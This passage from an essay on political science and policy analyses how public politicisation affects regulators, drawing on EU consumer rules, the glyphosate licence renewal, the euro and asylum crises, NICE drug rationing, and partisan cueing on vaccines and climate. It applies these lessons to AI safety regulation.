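Even so, toy safety is one of the unclear cases, because other parts of the proposal gave producers more freedom. Officials tightened the provisions that the scandal had drawn public attention to, such as those on chemicals, but those provisions may or may not have covered the greatest risks to children. Rauh measured whether a proposal favoured consumers over producers, and a rule can favour consumers without matching the risks any better.

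### What happened when the argument died down

In 2001 the health and consumer department was also planning a general duty on companies to trade fairly. In 2002 and 2003, when the EU was less in dispute, officials narrowed the duty to a defined set of forbidden practices. Newspapers reported on unfair online trading as much as before, so the calmer mood about the EU probably explains the change. It also made the law less adaptable, because a list of forbidden practices has to be amended to cover new tricks that a general duty can already cover.

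Something similar happened with food additives. In 2005, when politicisation was high, officials considered approving additives only for a limited time, so that each would have to be reviewed again. They dropped the idea as politicisation declined and producers objected.

### How far to trust the pattern

Lobbying by consumer groups does not explain these changes by itself. The groups lobbied on 16 of the 17 proposals and consistently asked for stricter rules, but the Commission closely followed their demands only when both the EU and the issue were getting public attention. Quite often it adopted demands it had earlier rejected. Changes of personnel don't explain much either. The political head of the responsible department changed during drafting in ten cases, and Rauh found no resulting change in the proposed level of consumer protection.

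Oleart Perez-Seoane finds the argument convincing but points to two weaknesses. The study measures attention to each issue from newspapers in Britain, France, Germany and Spain, so it would miss a scandal confined to Poland. And all the interviews were with Commission officials, although consumer and business groups could have described their own tactics. Officials may also prefer to remember that they were serving citizens rather than giving in to somebody.

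Public attention sometimes comes from within the regulator. The transport department had publicised airlines' failings before it regulated them, and the health and consumer department used the toy recalls against its rival. The health and consumer department also used the politicised summer of 2001 to commit itself publicly to strict rules on consumer credit, including mortgages, although it had agreed to milder ones with the Commission's financial services officials. It then won the support of the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, according to Oleart Perez-Seoane. Some officials evidently used publicity in arguments with colleagues. This makes it harder to say that public attention caused the stricter proposals, since the officials who wanted them sometimes created the attention.

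National governments also limit the Commission, which can only propose a law and needs enough of them to accept it. Its officials removed a compulsory colour-coded label from the food information proposal because they expected governments to object. Rauh's study therefore explains how strong a regulator's proposals are better than it explains whether they are adopted.

### Glyphosate

All 17 cases concern drafting new laws, but regulators also have to apply existing ones, and scientific evidence usually matters more when they do. Bazzan and Migliorati (2020), in *Expertise, politics and public opinion at the crossroads of the European Commission's decision-making*, studied a decision of this kind, the renewal of the EU licence for the weedkiller glyphosate between 2015 and 2017.

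The procedure gives experts a large role. A national authority assesses the substance, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency, reviews the assessment. The Commission then proposes a decision to a committee of national representatives. Approval requires 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If there is no such majority for or against, an appeal committee votes. If that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission can decide alone. Decisions on genetically modified crops had repeatedly deadlocked in this way.

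The glyphosate renewal drew little public attention at first. Bazzan and Migliorati found one item on glyphosate on the EU news site Euractiv for 2013 and 2014, and 266 for 2015 to 2017. The change came in March 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The Commission responded as a technocratic body would, making no public statements and asking EFSA to take the new report into account. In November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The scientist Christopher Portier protested in an open letter with 95 co-signatories.

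In March 2016 the Commission wanted to renew the licence for the full 15 years, in line with EFSA's advice. Italy, France, Sweden and the Netherlands resisted, and the Commission postponed the vote. The European Parliament called for seven years in a non-binding resolution. The Commission postponed the vote again in May, and in June the health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, announced that the decision was now up to the member states. When they voted that month, 20 countries were in favour, one was against and seven abstained, which was not enough to approve the renewal. The appeal committee also failed to agree.

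The Commission now had the legal power to decide and an expert assessment to rely on, but it extended the licence for only 18 months and asked another EU body, the European Chemicals Agency, to examine the substance. In September the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that it was "not democracy" for the Commission to have to decide whenever governments could not.

The chemicals agency also found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. By then more than a million people were signing a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission, calling for a ban. The Parliament demanded a phase-out by the end of 2022. The Commission reduced its proposal to five years, and the committee deadlocked again in November 2017. The appeal committee then approved the five-year proposal, but only because the German agriculture minister defied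 his government's instructions and voted in favour.

Bazzan and Migliorati read the five-year proposal as a concession to the public rather than an attempt to win member states' votes. Romania, Poland and Bulgaria, with 13 per cent of the EU's population, withheld their support because they thought five years too short. Belgium and Austria, whose opposition owed much to the petition, had only about 3 per cent. On these figures, the Commission would have gained more support by staying at ten years, but the comparison leaves out France and Italy, which also voted against and have more people than those five countries together. Officials may have shortened the licence partly to win them over. The two motives are difficult to separate with only six interviews.

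### What the dispute did to the science

The Commission never rejected its agencies' conclusions. It told the petitioners that it had no basis for proposing a ban, and Andriukaitis told members of the Parliament that the companies would go to court if he imposed one. The scientific assessment therefore still limited the Commission's options, but it no longer determined the decision. Neither agency had found a reason to choose five years over 15, and in its reply to the petition the Commission presented the shorter period as a response to the demands of citizens and the Parliament.

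Asking a second agency for an opinion could reassure people who doubted EFSA's, and Andriukaitis defended it as a precaution. But it also suggested that EFSA's judgement had not been enough, even though the Commission had no scientific reason of its own to reject it. The second agency agreed with EFSA, and the campaign for a ban continued.

Some of the distrust had better grounds than the cancer headline. In September 2017 newspapers reported that large parts of the official assessment repeated the text of Monsanto's application. Later, an international team of journalists that included Átlátszó, a Hungarian investigative outlet, found that the producers had selected the scientific literature for an EU review of glyphosate. Of more than 12,000 studies, the producers judged 191 relevant and reliable. Public attention had exposed a real weakness in the process. Critics had reason to question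 its independence, although none of this shows that EFSA reached the wrong conclusion.

*The glyphosate saga and the fading democratic legitimacy of European Union risk regulation*, a legal critique, criticises the Commission's appeal to "sound science" and considers the case in terms of socially acceptable risk, which is partly a political question. That argument would have justified a shorter licence if the Commission had made it openly from the start. Instead, the Commission first presented the matter as scientific and then shortened the licence as opposition grew, so an observer could easily conclude that the science had been negotiable.

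EFSA declined to let Bazzan and Migliorati interview its staff, to avoid further controversy. If other expert bodies react the same way, the public will hear less from the people who did the assessment just when it is most interested in their work.

### When there is no obvious popular answer

Rauh warns against applying the model everywhere. Consumer protection is an easy case because officials can predict what most people will like, such as safe toys. On migration or social policy, people want incompatible things, so any clear position will anger a large share of them. The model predicts that public attention to these issues will make the Commission hesitate to take a position.

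The glyphosate case suggests that the boundary does not follow policy areas neatly. The issue was consumer protection, but farmers wanted the product, environmental groups wanted a ban, and governments disagreed. The Commission postponed votes and blamed the member states, much as the model predicts when the public is divided. It made a concession only later.

Evidence on the Commission's agenda complicates Rauh's prediction. Koop, Reh and Bressanelli, in *The European Commission is no longer technocratic*, analysed almost 2,000 laws from 1999 to 2019 and found that the Commission was more likely to prioritise a law if the public cared about the issue. This held even for migration, where public concern and the number of priorities jumped together under Juncker. Hostility to the EU did not stop the Commission from setting priorities, but did make it more likely to withdraw proposals. A divided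 public therefore doesn't necessarily keep an issue off the agenda. But Rauh's prediction concerns the harder step of saying what should be done, such as who should take in migrants, rather than announcing that migration matters.

### Toys, migration and AI

None of these studies covers AI safety, so their implications for it are inferred. They apply most directly to the EU's AI Office because it is part of the Commission.

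Testing AI products before release looks most like toy safety. A few wealthy companies would pay for the tests, everyone else could benefit, and voters need no technical knowledge to ask whether anybody has checked a product. We should therefore expect a regulator that wants to keep its powers to favour compulsory tests after a scandal. The airlines' experience suggests that a voluntary testing agreement may not protect companies for long once the public pays attention.

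The resemblance to toy safety is weaker for the quality of AI tests, which the public finds much harder to judge than the danger of a doll with poisonous paint. A regulator can earn public credit by announcing that every powerful model must pass a test, but it will earn much less by replacing a weak test with a better one. Public attention may therefore do more to make a testing rule strong than to match it to the risk.

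Slowing AI development looks more like migration. Even if polls show majority support for the general idea, an actual limit would affect people outside the AI companies. Patients might wait longer for a treatment, businesses would lose tools they had planned to use, and some voters would worry about a rival country getting ahead. A regulator that could order a slowdown would probably put the subject high on its agenda and then ask for another study, or insist that ministers decide. The delay would be frustrating if the danger were urgent, but it would not be mere cowardice, because the decision depends on values as much as on expertise.

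A dispute over a single model could follow the glyphosate pattern. A public testing body might find a new model safe enough to release, while a respected university group finds that it gives dangerous help to amateur biologists. Without agreed thresholds for severe risk, both could defend their conclusions. A regulator under public pressure might then allow the release for six months and order a third assessment. A short approval can make technical sense for AI because new methods of misuse may appear within weeks. But if the regulator had planned to allow two years and shortened the period only after protests, it would struggle to persuade people that its reason was technical.

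The British AI Security Institute has different incentives, because it has few legal powers to defend and depends on developers' cooperation. If it publicly criticised a developer, it might please voters but have less to test. When the public becomes alarmed, the institute's easiest way to look useful may be to publish more research, which does not require any company to change a model.

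## How public conflict limited European integration and how governments worked around it

The Commission officials in Rauh's study could win over a sceptical public with a popular rule on toys or air travel, but they had less to offer voters who objected to the EU having any authority. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks built a theory, postfunctionalism, around that objection. Older theories of European integration held that national governments transfer powers to common institutions to solve problems that cross borders. Hooghe and Marks agree that these problems exist, but they doubt that voters will always let governments solve them this way.

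### From permissive consensus to constraining dissensus

For the first few decades of European integration, most voters left it to their leaders. Ministers, officials and business groups settled tariffs and farm prices among themselves, and integration rarely decided an election. Political scientists call this vague public approval a "permissive consensus". It weakened after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which prepared the single currency and brought the EU into matters that people associated with their own state. Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, call what followed a "constraining dissensus". Leaders still negotiate, but they have to consider what voters at home will punish.

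According to the theory, people's views on where power should lie follow three separate logics: efficiency, distribution and identity. A common asylum system involves all three. One system may be cheaper to run than 27 (efficiency), but some countries will take in more refugees and pay more than others (distribution). Somebody must also decide who may join a national community, and a voter who feels exclusively Hungarian or French may not accept an office in Brussels doing so (identity).

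Identity matters more when the public decides. Ministries and business groups care mainly about costs and markets, and they can compromise over money. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, point to public opinion research in which economic interest is often a weaker influence than religion, ethnicity or attachment to a community. Few voters can work out how a treaty will affect their income, but most have some feeling about whether foreigners should make their country's laws. Nationalist parties have a strong incentive to appeal to that feeling. Compromise over identity is also hard, so the result can be worse than deadlock, because a country may leave the EU.

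### Votes in France, the Netherlands and Britain

In 2004 the EU's 25 governments signed a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe. French voters rejected it in May 2005, with about 55 per cent against, and Dutch voters rejected it three days later, with about 62 per cent against. The Dutch government had campaigned for the treaty, but Verhoef (2020) recounts in *Reluctant Europhiles* that the support shown in early polls faded once the campaign began. Every member state had to ratify the text, so the two rejections were enough to stop it.

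These votes are stronger evidence that referendums constrain governments than that voters said no because of identity. Many French opponents were on the left and complained that the treaty put markets before social protection, which is largely a complaint about distribution. The constraint also didn't last. Governments moved most of the content into the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, without the word "constitution", and the French and Dutch parliaments ratified it without asking the voters again. Only Ireland put it to a referendum. Voters there rejected it in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after their government obtained some assurances. Schimmelfennig (2019), in *Getting around no*, calls referendums the most direct way politicisation affects EU decisions, but argues that governments keep considerable room for manoeuvre even after losing one.

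Britain's vote to leave the EU in 2016 fits the theory much better. The prime minister, David Cameron, had promised a referendum to stop the rise of the anti-EU party UKIP and to quiet Conservative rebels. In the short run, the promise ended UKIP's electoral threat and led the rebels to campaign for the Conservative majority they needed to get their vote. According to Hooghe and Marks, the two sides in the referendum campaign never really argued about the same thing. Remainers predicted economic damage and avoided any mention of European identity. Leavers spoke of national self-determination and answered the economic warnings by promising money for the health service and trade with the Commonwealth. Immigration was the decisive issue, and 52 per cent voted to leave, although the EU bought more than 43 per cent of British exports.

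The Brexit referendum result gave the government "just a single bit of information" and did not show which trade-offs voters would accept. Britain left the single market and the customs union at the end of 2020, although scholars who explain integration by economic interest had expected it to leave the EU formally but stay in the single market in substance.

### More integration in the middle of a public fight

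The euro crisis is the main evidence against the theory of constraining dissensus. In late 2009 Greece revealed that its deficit was far larger than it had reported. Investors began to doubt whether several euro countries could repay their debts, and the EU treaties prohibited a bailout. Northern voters did not want to pay for the south, and southern voters did not want the spending cuts that came with the loans. Trust in the EU fell towards historic lows, and parties hostile to it grew. Under the theory, governments should have held on to their powers.

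Governments gave up a good deal of power. Schimmelfennig (2017) lists the results in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*: a permanent rescue fund with 80 billion euros of capital from the eurozone countries, supervision of the largest banks by the European Central Bank, a common fund for winding up failed banks, and checks on national budgets before parliaments adopt them.

Franchino and Mariotto (2020), in *Politicisation and Economic Governance Design*, measured the change by coding the main provisions of 17 legal acts on economic policy adopted between 1993 and 2013. They recorded whether each provision tightened or loosened governments' duties, and whether it gave decisions to the Council, where national ministers vote, or to the Commission. Before 2005, no provision gave the Commission real authority of its own. The 2005 reform, which attracted little public attention,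 added six that did. The crisis-year reforms, which the public was watching, raised the total almost tenfold, and 77 per cent of the delegating provisions concerned enforcement.

The count treats every provision as equally important, so a power to set data formats counts as much as a power to declare a country in breach. Ministers also kept the main decisions on sanctions, and the limits on the Commission increased along with its powers. Even so, Franchino and Mariotto can fairly conclude that governments did not react to public conflict by taking control back. They caution that broken budget rules and quarrels between governments had set off the public conflict, so one case of this kind doesn't show that politicisation has no effect on the design of rules.

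Hooghe and Marks have a partial answer. In 2009 they had already tentatively suggested that public conflict might produce both less integration and more delegation, because governments would hand over disputed matters to get them out of public view. They also point out that governments never seriously considered including in the crisis reforms a common budget large enough to support weak economies, and that the measures they did adopt came late and cost both north and south more than necessary. In the terms used for AI safety rules, public conflict made the reforms fit the problem less well and moved decisions towards unelected bodies, but it did not prevent adoption.

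### How governments avoided the voters

*Comparing the Politicisation of EU Integration during the Euro and Schengen Crises* (Schuette, 2019) describes several "conflict-minimising strategies". Mainstream parties form coalitions that keep Eurosceptics out of office. Governments avoid referendums and delegate decisions to unelected bodies. They also prefer rules to common spending, because a rule that looks neutral makes it harder to see who pays.

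Avoiding referendums took some effort. In 2011 the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on a rescue package but dropped it within days under pressure from other governments. Irish voters approved a new treaty on budget discipline in 2012, but they could not have blocked it for everyone else, because it needed ratification by only 12 eurozone countries to take effect. In a referendum in July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms. About a week later their government accepted a programme at least as strict.

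Governments worked around public conflict over the euro because they feared what would happen if countries left it. Schimmelfennig cites a rough estimate by the bank UBS that leaving would cost a weaker country 40 to 50 per cent of its annual output in the first year, and a strong one such as Germany 20 to 25 per cent. The asylum crisis of 2015 provoked just as much public conflict, but Schimmelfennig finds no similar step forward in integration. Governments agreed to relocate 160,000 refugees and by April 2017 had moved fewer than a tenth of them. They gave the EU's border agency more money and staff, but refused to let it send guards to a country without that country's consent. Governments had less reason to act together on asylum because a state could close its own border and bear the consequences, whereas no state could calm the bond markets alone.

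Schuette explains the difference partly by the kind of conflict. During the euro crisis people argued mostly about money, and Eurosceptic parties were mostly out of power. During the asylum crisis they argued about nationhood, and Eurosceptics governed several important countries. This is what one would expect if identity constrains governments most. Two crises are too few to show which explanation is better, especially since the causes are connected. Governments that badly need an agreement will also try hard to keep the argument on money. Schuette also reports disagreement over how far the euro crisis involved the wider public. In one large set of newspaper data, heads of government and ministers did most of the arguing, although the data end in 2012 and omit the debtor countries. If voters mainly watched, the crisis was an easier test for governments than it looked.

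### Managing politicisation

In *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, Schimmelfennig argues that governments and EU bodies stir up or damp down public conflict as it suits them, depending mainly on how strong the outside pressure is and whether a government can cope with it alone. On this reasoning, a government that needs its neighbours will present a bailout as a technical matter, while one that can close its border will appeal publicly to sovereignty. Schimmelfennig also holds governments responsible for their predicament, because they gave the EU a great deal of authority but kept the money, administrative capacity and public legitimacy it would need to use that authority well.

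Dermot Hodson, Uwe Puetter and other "new intergovernmentalists" are more worried about the consequences. In their view, governments went around Eurosceptic voters rather than giving way to them. Mainstream parties of the left and right kept to the same European policy, and people who wanted a different one moved to parties outside the mainstream. Each time governments get around these voters, they therefore add to the resentment that makes them need to do it again. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can say in advance how much resentment the system can bear. New intergovernmentalists also hold that governments prefer to control new powers themselves, but the Commission and the central bank gained powers in the euro crisis, which is awkward for that claim. Hodson, in *The New Intergovernmentalism and the Euro Crisis*, replies that critics overlook how much of the rescue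 depended on consensus among governments and how varied the forms of delegation were.

EU bodies make similar choices. Bressanelli and colleagues argue that they want to preserve the EU and their own powers, and that public conflict can restrain or embolden them depending on how they interpret it. The EU's Court of Justice has become more cautious when governments and publics contest its authority. The European Central Bank, by contrast, began to speak publicly about more than monetary policy. A body takes open political action if it thinks national politicians and the public will accept it, and otherwise tries to make itself less visible. But researchers usually infer how a body interpreted the conflict from what it then did, so almost any reaction can be made to fit the account afterwards. This makes the account more useful for describing responses than for predicting them.

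### When the expert body becomes the target

Handing a dispute to experts can start another dispute. *Rationing drugs in England and France* (Onoda, 2023) compares two countries that set up expert agencies to judge whether public money should pay for particular medicines. England created the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) in 1999. If NICE found that a drug was poor value for money, its guidance was final for the National Health Service. France created the Haute Autorité de Santé in 2004 but left the final decision to the health minister.

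NICE rejected some expensive cancer drugs. Drug companies and patient groups responded with publicity campaigns, which newspapers covered heavily. Newspapers could easily photograph patients who were denied a drug, but nobody could identify the patients who would have gone without treatment if the money had been spent on it. Before the 2010 election, Cameron promised a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had rejected. The fund had spent £968 million by March 2015. NICE kept its formal powers, but politicians had created a way to bypass its decisions on cancer drugs, the area people cared about most.

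France had fewer such battles because ministers refused to start them. Throughout the 2000s, ministers of both left and right kept paying for drugs that the agency thought had too little benefit. One of them, Xavier Bertrand, explained that a minister had to "take into account the social reality". The policy was stable, but the experts' advice often had no effect. One drug they had judged insufficient, the diabetes treatment Mediator, allegedly caused between 500 and 2,000 deaths before it was withdrawn in 2009.

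Onoda's comparison suggests that delegation can make policy less durable, although it is often supposed to make policy last. A regulator with real discretion can impose losses that no minister would risk imposing, and the losers then campaign against it. This happens only if the regulator is independent enough to make the unpopular decision and the public can see who loses. Onoda is careful about generalising from one policy in two countries.

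The dispute over Italy's budget in 2019 started from a number. The EU's fiscal rules don't judge a government by its deficit alone, because every deficit grows in a recession. They correct it with the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce if it used its workers and machines at a normal rate. A negative gap means that the economy has slack. In simplified form, with both quantities as percentages of national output and 0.5 as a typical value for how strongly budgets react to the economy:

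structural balance = actual balance − 0.5 × output gap

Suppose a country has a deficit of 2 per cent, or an actual balance of −2. If the output gap is −1, the structural balance is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. If the gap is −3, the structural balance is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The rules generally require a country that is off target to improve its structural balance by 0.5 points a year, so a two-point disagreement about the gap changes the balance by one point, which is equivalent to two years of cuts.

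Economists cannot observe the output gap, so they use assumptions about productivity and how far unemployment can fall before wages rise faster to estimate what the economy could produce. Franchino and Mariotto note that yearly revisions of the structural balance exceed the half-point adjustment that the rules demand. In 2019 critics, including economists at banks and research institutes, argued publicly that the Commission's method understated the slack in Italy's economy and led the Commission to demand too much austerity.

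After the debt crisis, EU policymakers adopted more technical rules to keep budget decisions away from political conflict. Locatelli argues that the rules instead brought experts' disagreements into those decisions. Once a contested estimate determined how much a country could spend, politicians could attack the rule by citing economists who rejected the estimate. NICE's critics had mostly objected to how its decisions affected patients, whereas Italian politicians who wanted to spend more could challenge the measurement itself and sound as if they were taking part in a scientific debate.

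### What carries over to AI regulation

Disputes over the EU were about who should hold authority over a nation, while most disputes over AI safety are about what companies may do. A national testing agency takes no power away from the nation, so voters who distrust Brussels have no similar reason to distrust a rule that makes developers test their models. The constraint that Hooghe and Marks describe is therefore unlikely to block ordinary AI regulation, as long as people argue about it in terms of safety and cost. The American dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws is closer to the EU case because it concerns who decides, but few people are as attached to their state as Leave voters were to Britain.

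If the international slowdown that AI company employees called for in their open letter led to an agency that could inspect data centres in every member country or halt a training run, its opponents could accept that AI is dangerous and still ask why foreigners should decide what their country's engineers build. Broad concern about AI would give the agency little protection, because voters who want strict rules may also want their own government to write them.

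A narrow agreement would be less exposed to public conflict. Hooghe and Marks observe that governments can specify an agreement on oil tanker safety quite precisely, but one that creates broad authority over economic exchange has to stay open-ended and so invites later dispute. A treaty requiring governments to report large training runs would resemble the tanker agreement. But any threshold based on computing power goes out of date, so somebody would need the authority to revise the treaty's definition of "large".

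The euro crisis suggests that governments will override public resistance when delay is obviously ruinous and none of them can cope alone. Finance ministers could see the cost of delay every day in rising interest rates. AI risk has no comparable daily measure, and a government may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it can protect itself by restricting models at home. Until a serious accident changes that belief, international AI control is likely to resemble asylum policy more than the euro rescue.

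The backlash against expert bodies carries over more directly, because it doesn't depend on national identity. Suppose a regulator withdraws a model that many disabled people use to manage their correspondence, because it also gives dangerous help to hackers. The users can describe their loss on television, and the developer has good reason to help them. The people protected from an attack won't know that the decision protected them. Politicians might then exempt assistive uses without changing the regulator's mandate, much as the Cancer Drugs Fund bypassed NICE. A body that cannot block anything, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is unlikely to provoke this reaction.

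Capability tests could also be disputed in AI policy as the output gap has been in fiscal policy. A test score is an estimate of what a model can do, and it depends on how long the testers work and which tools they give the model. If a law banned the release of any model above a certain score, a developer whose model scored slightly above the limit would hire its own experts to dispute the method, and some of their objections would probably be correct. Legislators might choose a fixed limit because it looks less political than an official's judgement, but the argument would then move to how the regulator calculates the score.

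## How a technical risk becomes tied to party identity

A better test can in principle settle a disagreement between a regulator's experts and a developer's experts about a test score. It helps much less once people decide which experts to believe based on their political party.

A new technical issue usually isn't tied to a party. Americans associate gun rights with Republicans and abortion rights with Democrats, but AI testing did not start out associated with either. Party leaders then take sides publicly, perhaps because they have to vote on a bill or want a campaign theme. Supporters who don't have time to study the issue treat those positions as partisan cues, or signals of which side is theirs. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) notes that people rely on these cues especially for issues like climate change, where the science goes well beyond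 what most of them know.

A voter who cannot check whether an AI model would help somebody make a pathogen has to trust someone, and it is reasonable to choose a person with similar values. This becomes a problem when a position on the risk signals which party someone belongs to, because people then judge evidence by who presents it. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) calls this "cultural cognition", the tendency to interpret evidence on a disputed risk to fit the view that prevails among one's peers. On such risks, the people who understand science best are often the most divided, since they are better at finding reasons for what their group already believes. Teaching the public more about AI would therefore not necessarily bring the parties together.

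### Four triggers in early state laws

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American state legislatures before the parties had settled positions on AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They also used votes, hearings and floor debates to trace four cases of AI regulation that became law between 2019 and 2022.

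The legislators largely agreed that AI was a problem. Seventy per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that could still divide them: how a bill defined the problem, which policy tool it used, which stakeholders took part, and which policy area it fell into.

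In Idaho, the way a problem was defined affected support for regulating it. In 2019 the state's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters warned about racial bias. Opponents denied that the problem existed. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept the public's right to inspect the software's documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

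In Illinois, the choice of policy tool mattered more. A 2019 bill required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment contained no means of enforcement, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it as a burden on business.

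Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified. The next year, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill restricting facial recognition, and the only two witnesses against it came from a security industry association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had opposed regulation the year before voted for this bill, even though it was stricter than the insurance law.

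The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which moved it partly out of criminal justice, an area where the parties have long disagreed. In the survey, 51 per cent of Democrats but only 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For self-driving vehicles, the figures were 28 and 31 per cent. Jacobson and colleagues call the strategy of placing a new issue in a less divided policy area "subsystem shopping". In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example similarly turned a dispute about bail into a discussion of how government uses software, and it interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

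Subsystem shopping can get a rule adopted, but the rule may end up weaker or less suited to the risk. Idaho's legislators agreed unanimously only after they dropped the requirement to test for bias. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it to prevent a stronger one. An AI safety bill that asks developers only to publish a document could win votes from both parties in the same way, then lose half of them when somebody proposes that a public body check the document.

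In the survey, Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. This divide is awkward for expert-led regulation, because it means that hiring the specialists a regulator needs already involves taking a side in an old argument about the size of government.

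The response rate was 2 per cent, so the respondents may well be atypical. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of all state legislators. The four cases also can't separate the effects of the triggers. Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses and policy area, and any of these could explain the different votes. Because the study includes only bills that passed, it would miss a trigger strong enough to defeat a bill.

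### Two vaccines

Two vaccines in the United States offer a useful comparison. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children or adolescents of a certain age against both. States required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with hardly any opposition. When the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, dozens of states considered requiring it, and by Kahan and Landrum's count all but one rejected the proposal.

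Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to how each vaccine reached the public. State legislatures long ago delegated the list of vaccines required for school to public health boards, which normally add a vaccine after the CDC recommends it. These boards work largely out of sight and give interest groups little reason to campaign. Parents then hear about the vaccine from a paediatrician they chose. Conservative and liberal families may choose different paediatricians, but they get the same advice because paediatricians mostly agree about vaccines. The hepatitis B vaccine followed this route, and its vaccination rate among 13- and 14-year-olds stayed above 90 per cent during the HPV dispute.

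Merck, the manufacturer of the first HPV vaccine, asked the Food and Drug Administration for accelerated approval, which required evidence of a serious enough threat. Only the threat to women qualified, because of cervical cancer, so the vaccine first appeared as an injection for girls against a sexually transmitted disease. Newspapers and magazines soon asked whether it would encourage promiscuity. Merck also paid for a national campaign to make state legislatures require the vaccine. The campaign used Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives knew for its support of sex education and abortion rights.

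In Texas, Merck made campaign contributions to the Republican governor, Rick Perry, a favourite of religious conservatives. Perry ordered that schoolgirls receive the vaccine, but reporters discovered the contributions and the legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Merck then ended its campaign. Religious groups had earlier promised not to oppose approval of the vaccine if nobody made it compulsory, so a quieter introduction was probably possible. The normal review led to approval for boys in 2009, and Rhode Island required the vaccine in 2015 through the ordinary administrative process.

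*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that supports the claim that signs of group conflict made matters worse. The researchers first measured people's values. Those who favoured traditional gender roles and individual autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while those with egalitarian and communal values tended to think the opposite. Balanced information made the two groups disagree more.

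The researchers then attributed the arguments to fictional public health experts. Other participants had guessed each expert's values from the way the expert was presented. The gap between the groups widened when an expert who seemed to share a reader's values made the argument the reader already favoured and an expert with opposite values made the other. It disappeared when the experts swapped arguments. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that openly describing the vaccine as a focus of conflict, as news reports did, also increased polarisation.

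Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to child at birth as well as through sex, so parents have reasons to vaccinate against it that have nothing to do with sex. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that every objection to the HPV vaccine would have applied equally to the hepatitis B vaccine and so cannot explain the different reactions. Comparing the two vaccines can't show how much of the difference came from Merck's campaign and how much from the diseases. The experiment is better evidence because it kept the vaccine the same and changed only the experts' apparent values.

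AI safety has no close equivalent of the paediatrician. Few people know an AI specialist personally, so they hear about dangerous capabilities from politicians, journalists and the companies themselves. AI regulation also cannot simply take the quiet route that hepatitis B took. Legislators had given health boards authority over vaccines long before, but a new AI regulator with legal powers usually needs a new law, and legislators have to take recorded positions on it. The Merck case gives companies a reason to be cautious about sponsoring safety laws. A developer that funds a campaign for compulsory testing may sincerely believe in the tests, but once reporters find the payments, voters can easily conclude that the danger was a sales pitch.

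### Climate change and the other party's leaders

Republican voters in the United States have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that many of them were reacting against Democrats as well as following Republican leaders and conservative commentators.

To test this, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014, and for each quarter from 2001. They used software to analyse news coverage and build matching series for the possible causes, including messages from leaders of each party. They found that changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with messages from party leaders, especially those from Democrats.

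Comparisons over time can mislead. Democrats may talk about climate more when they have a costly bill to pass, and the bill itself could alarm Republicans no matter who defended it. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. They interpret the experiment and the comparisons over time together as evidence that people take cues from the party they oppose as well as from their own. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and its users do not represent the whole electorate.

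If the finding carries over, Republican voters can become less worried about a safety risk even if no Republican leader denies it. Suppose that 60 per cent of each party's supporters worry about AI-assisted biological weapons. Democratic leaders then campaign on the danger for a year, while Republican leaders hardly mention it. Concern rises to 75 per cent among Democrats and falls to 45 per cent among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, average concern is still 60 per cent, so a newspaper that reports only the average will report no change. But most supporters of a Republican legislator who could safely have voted for a testing law a year earlier are now not worried about the risk.

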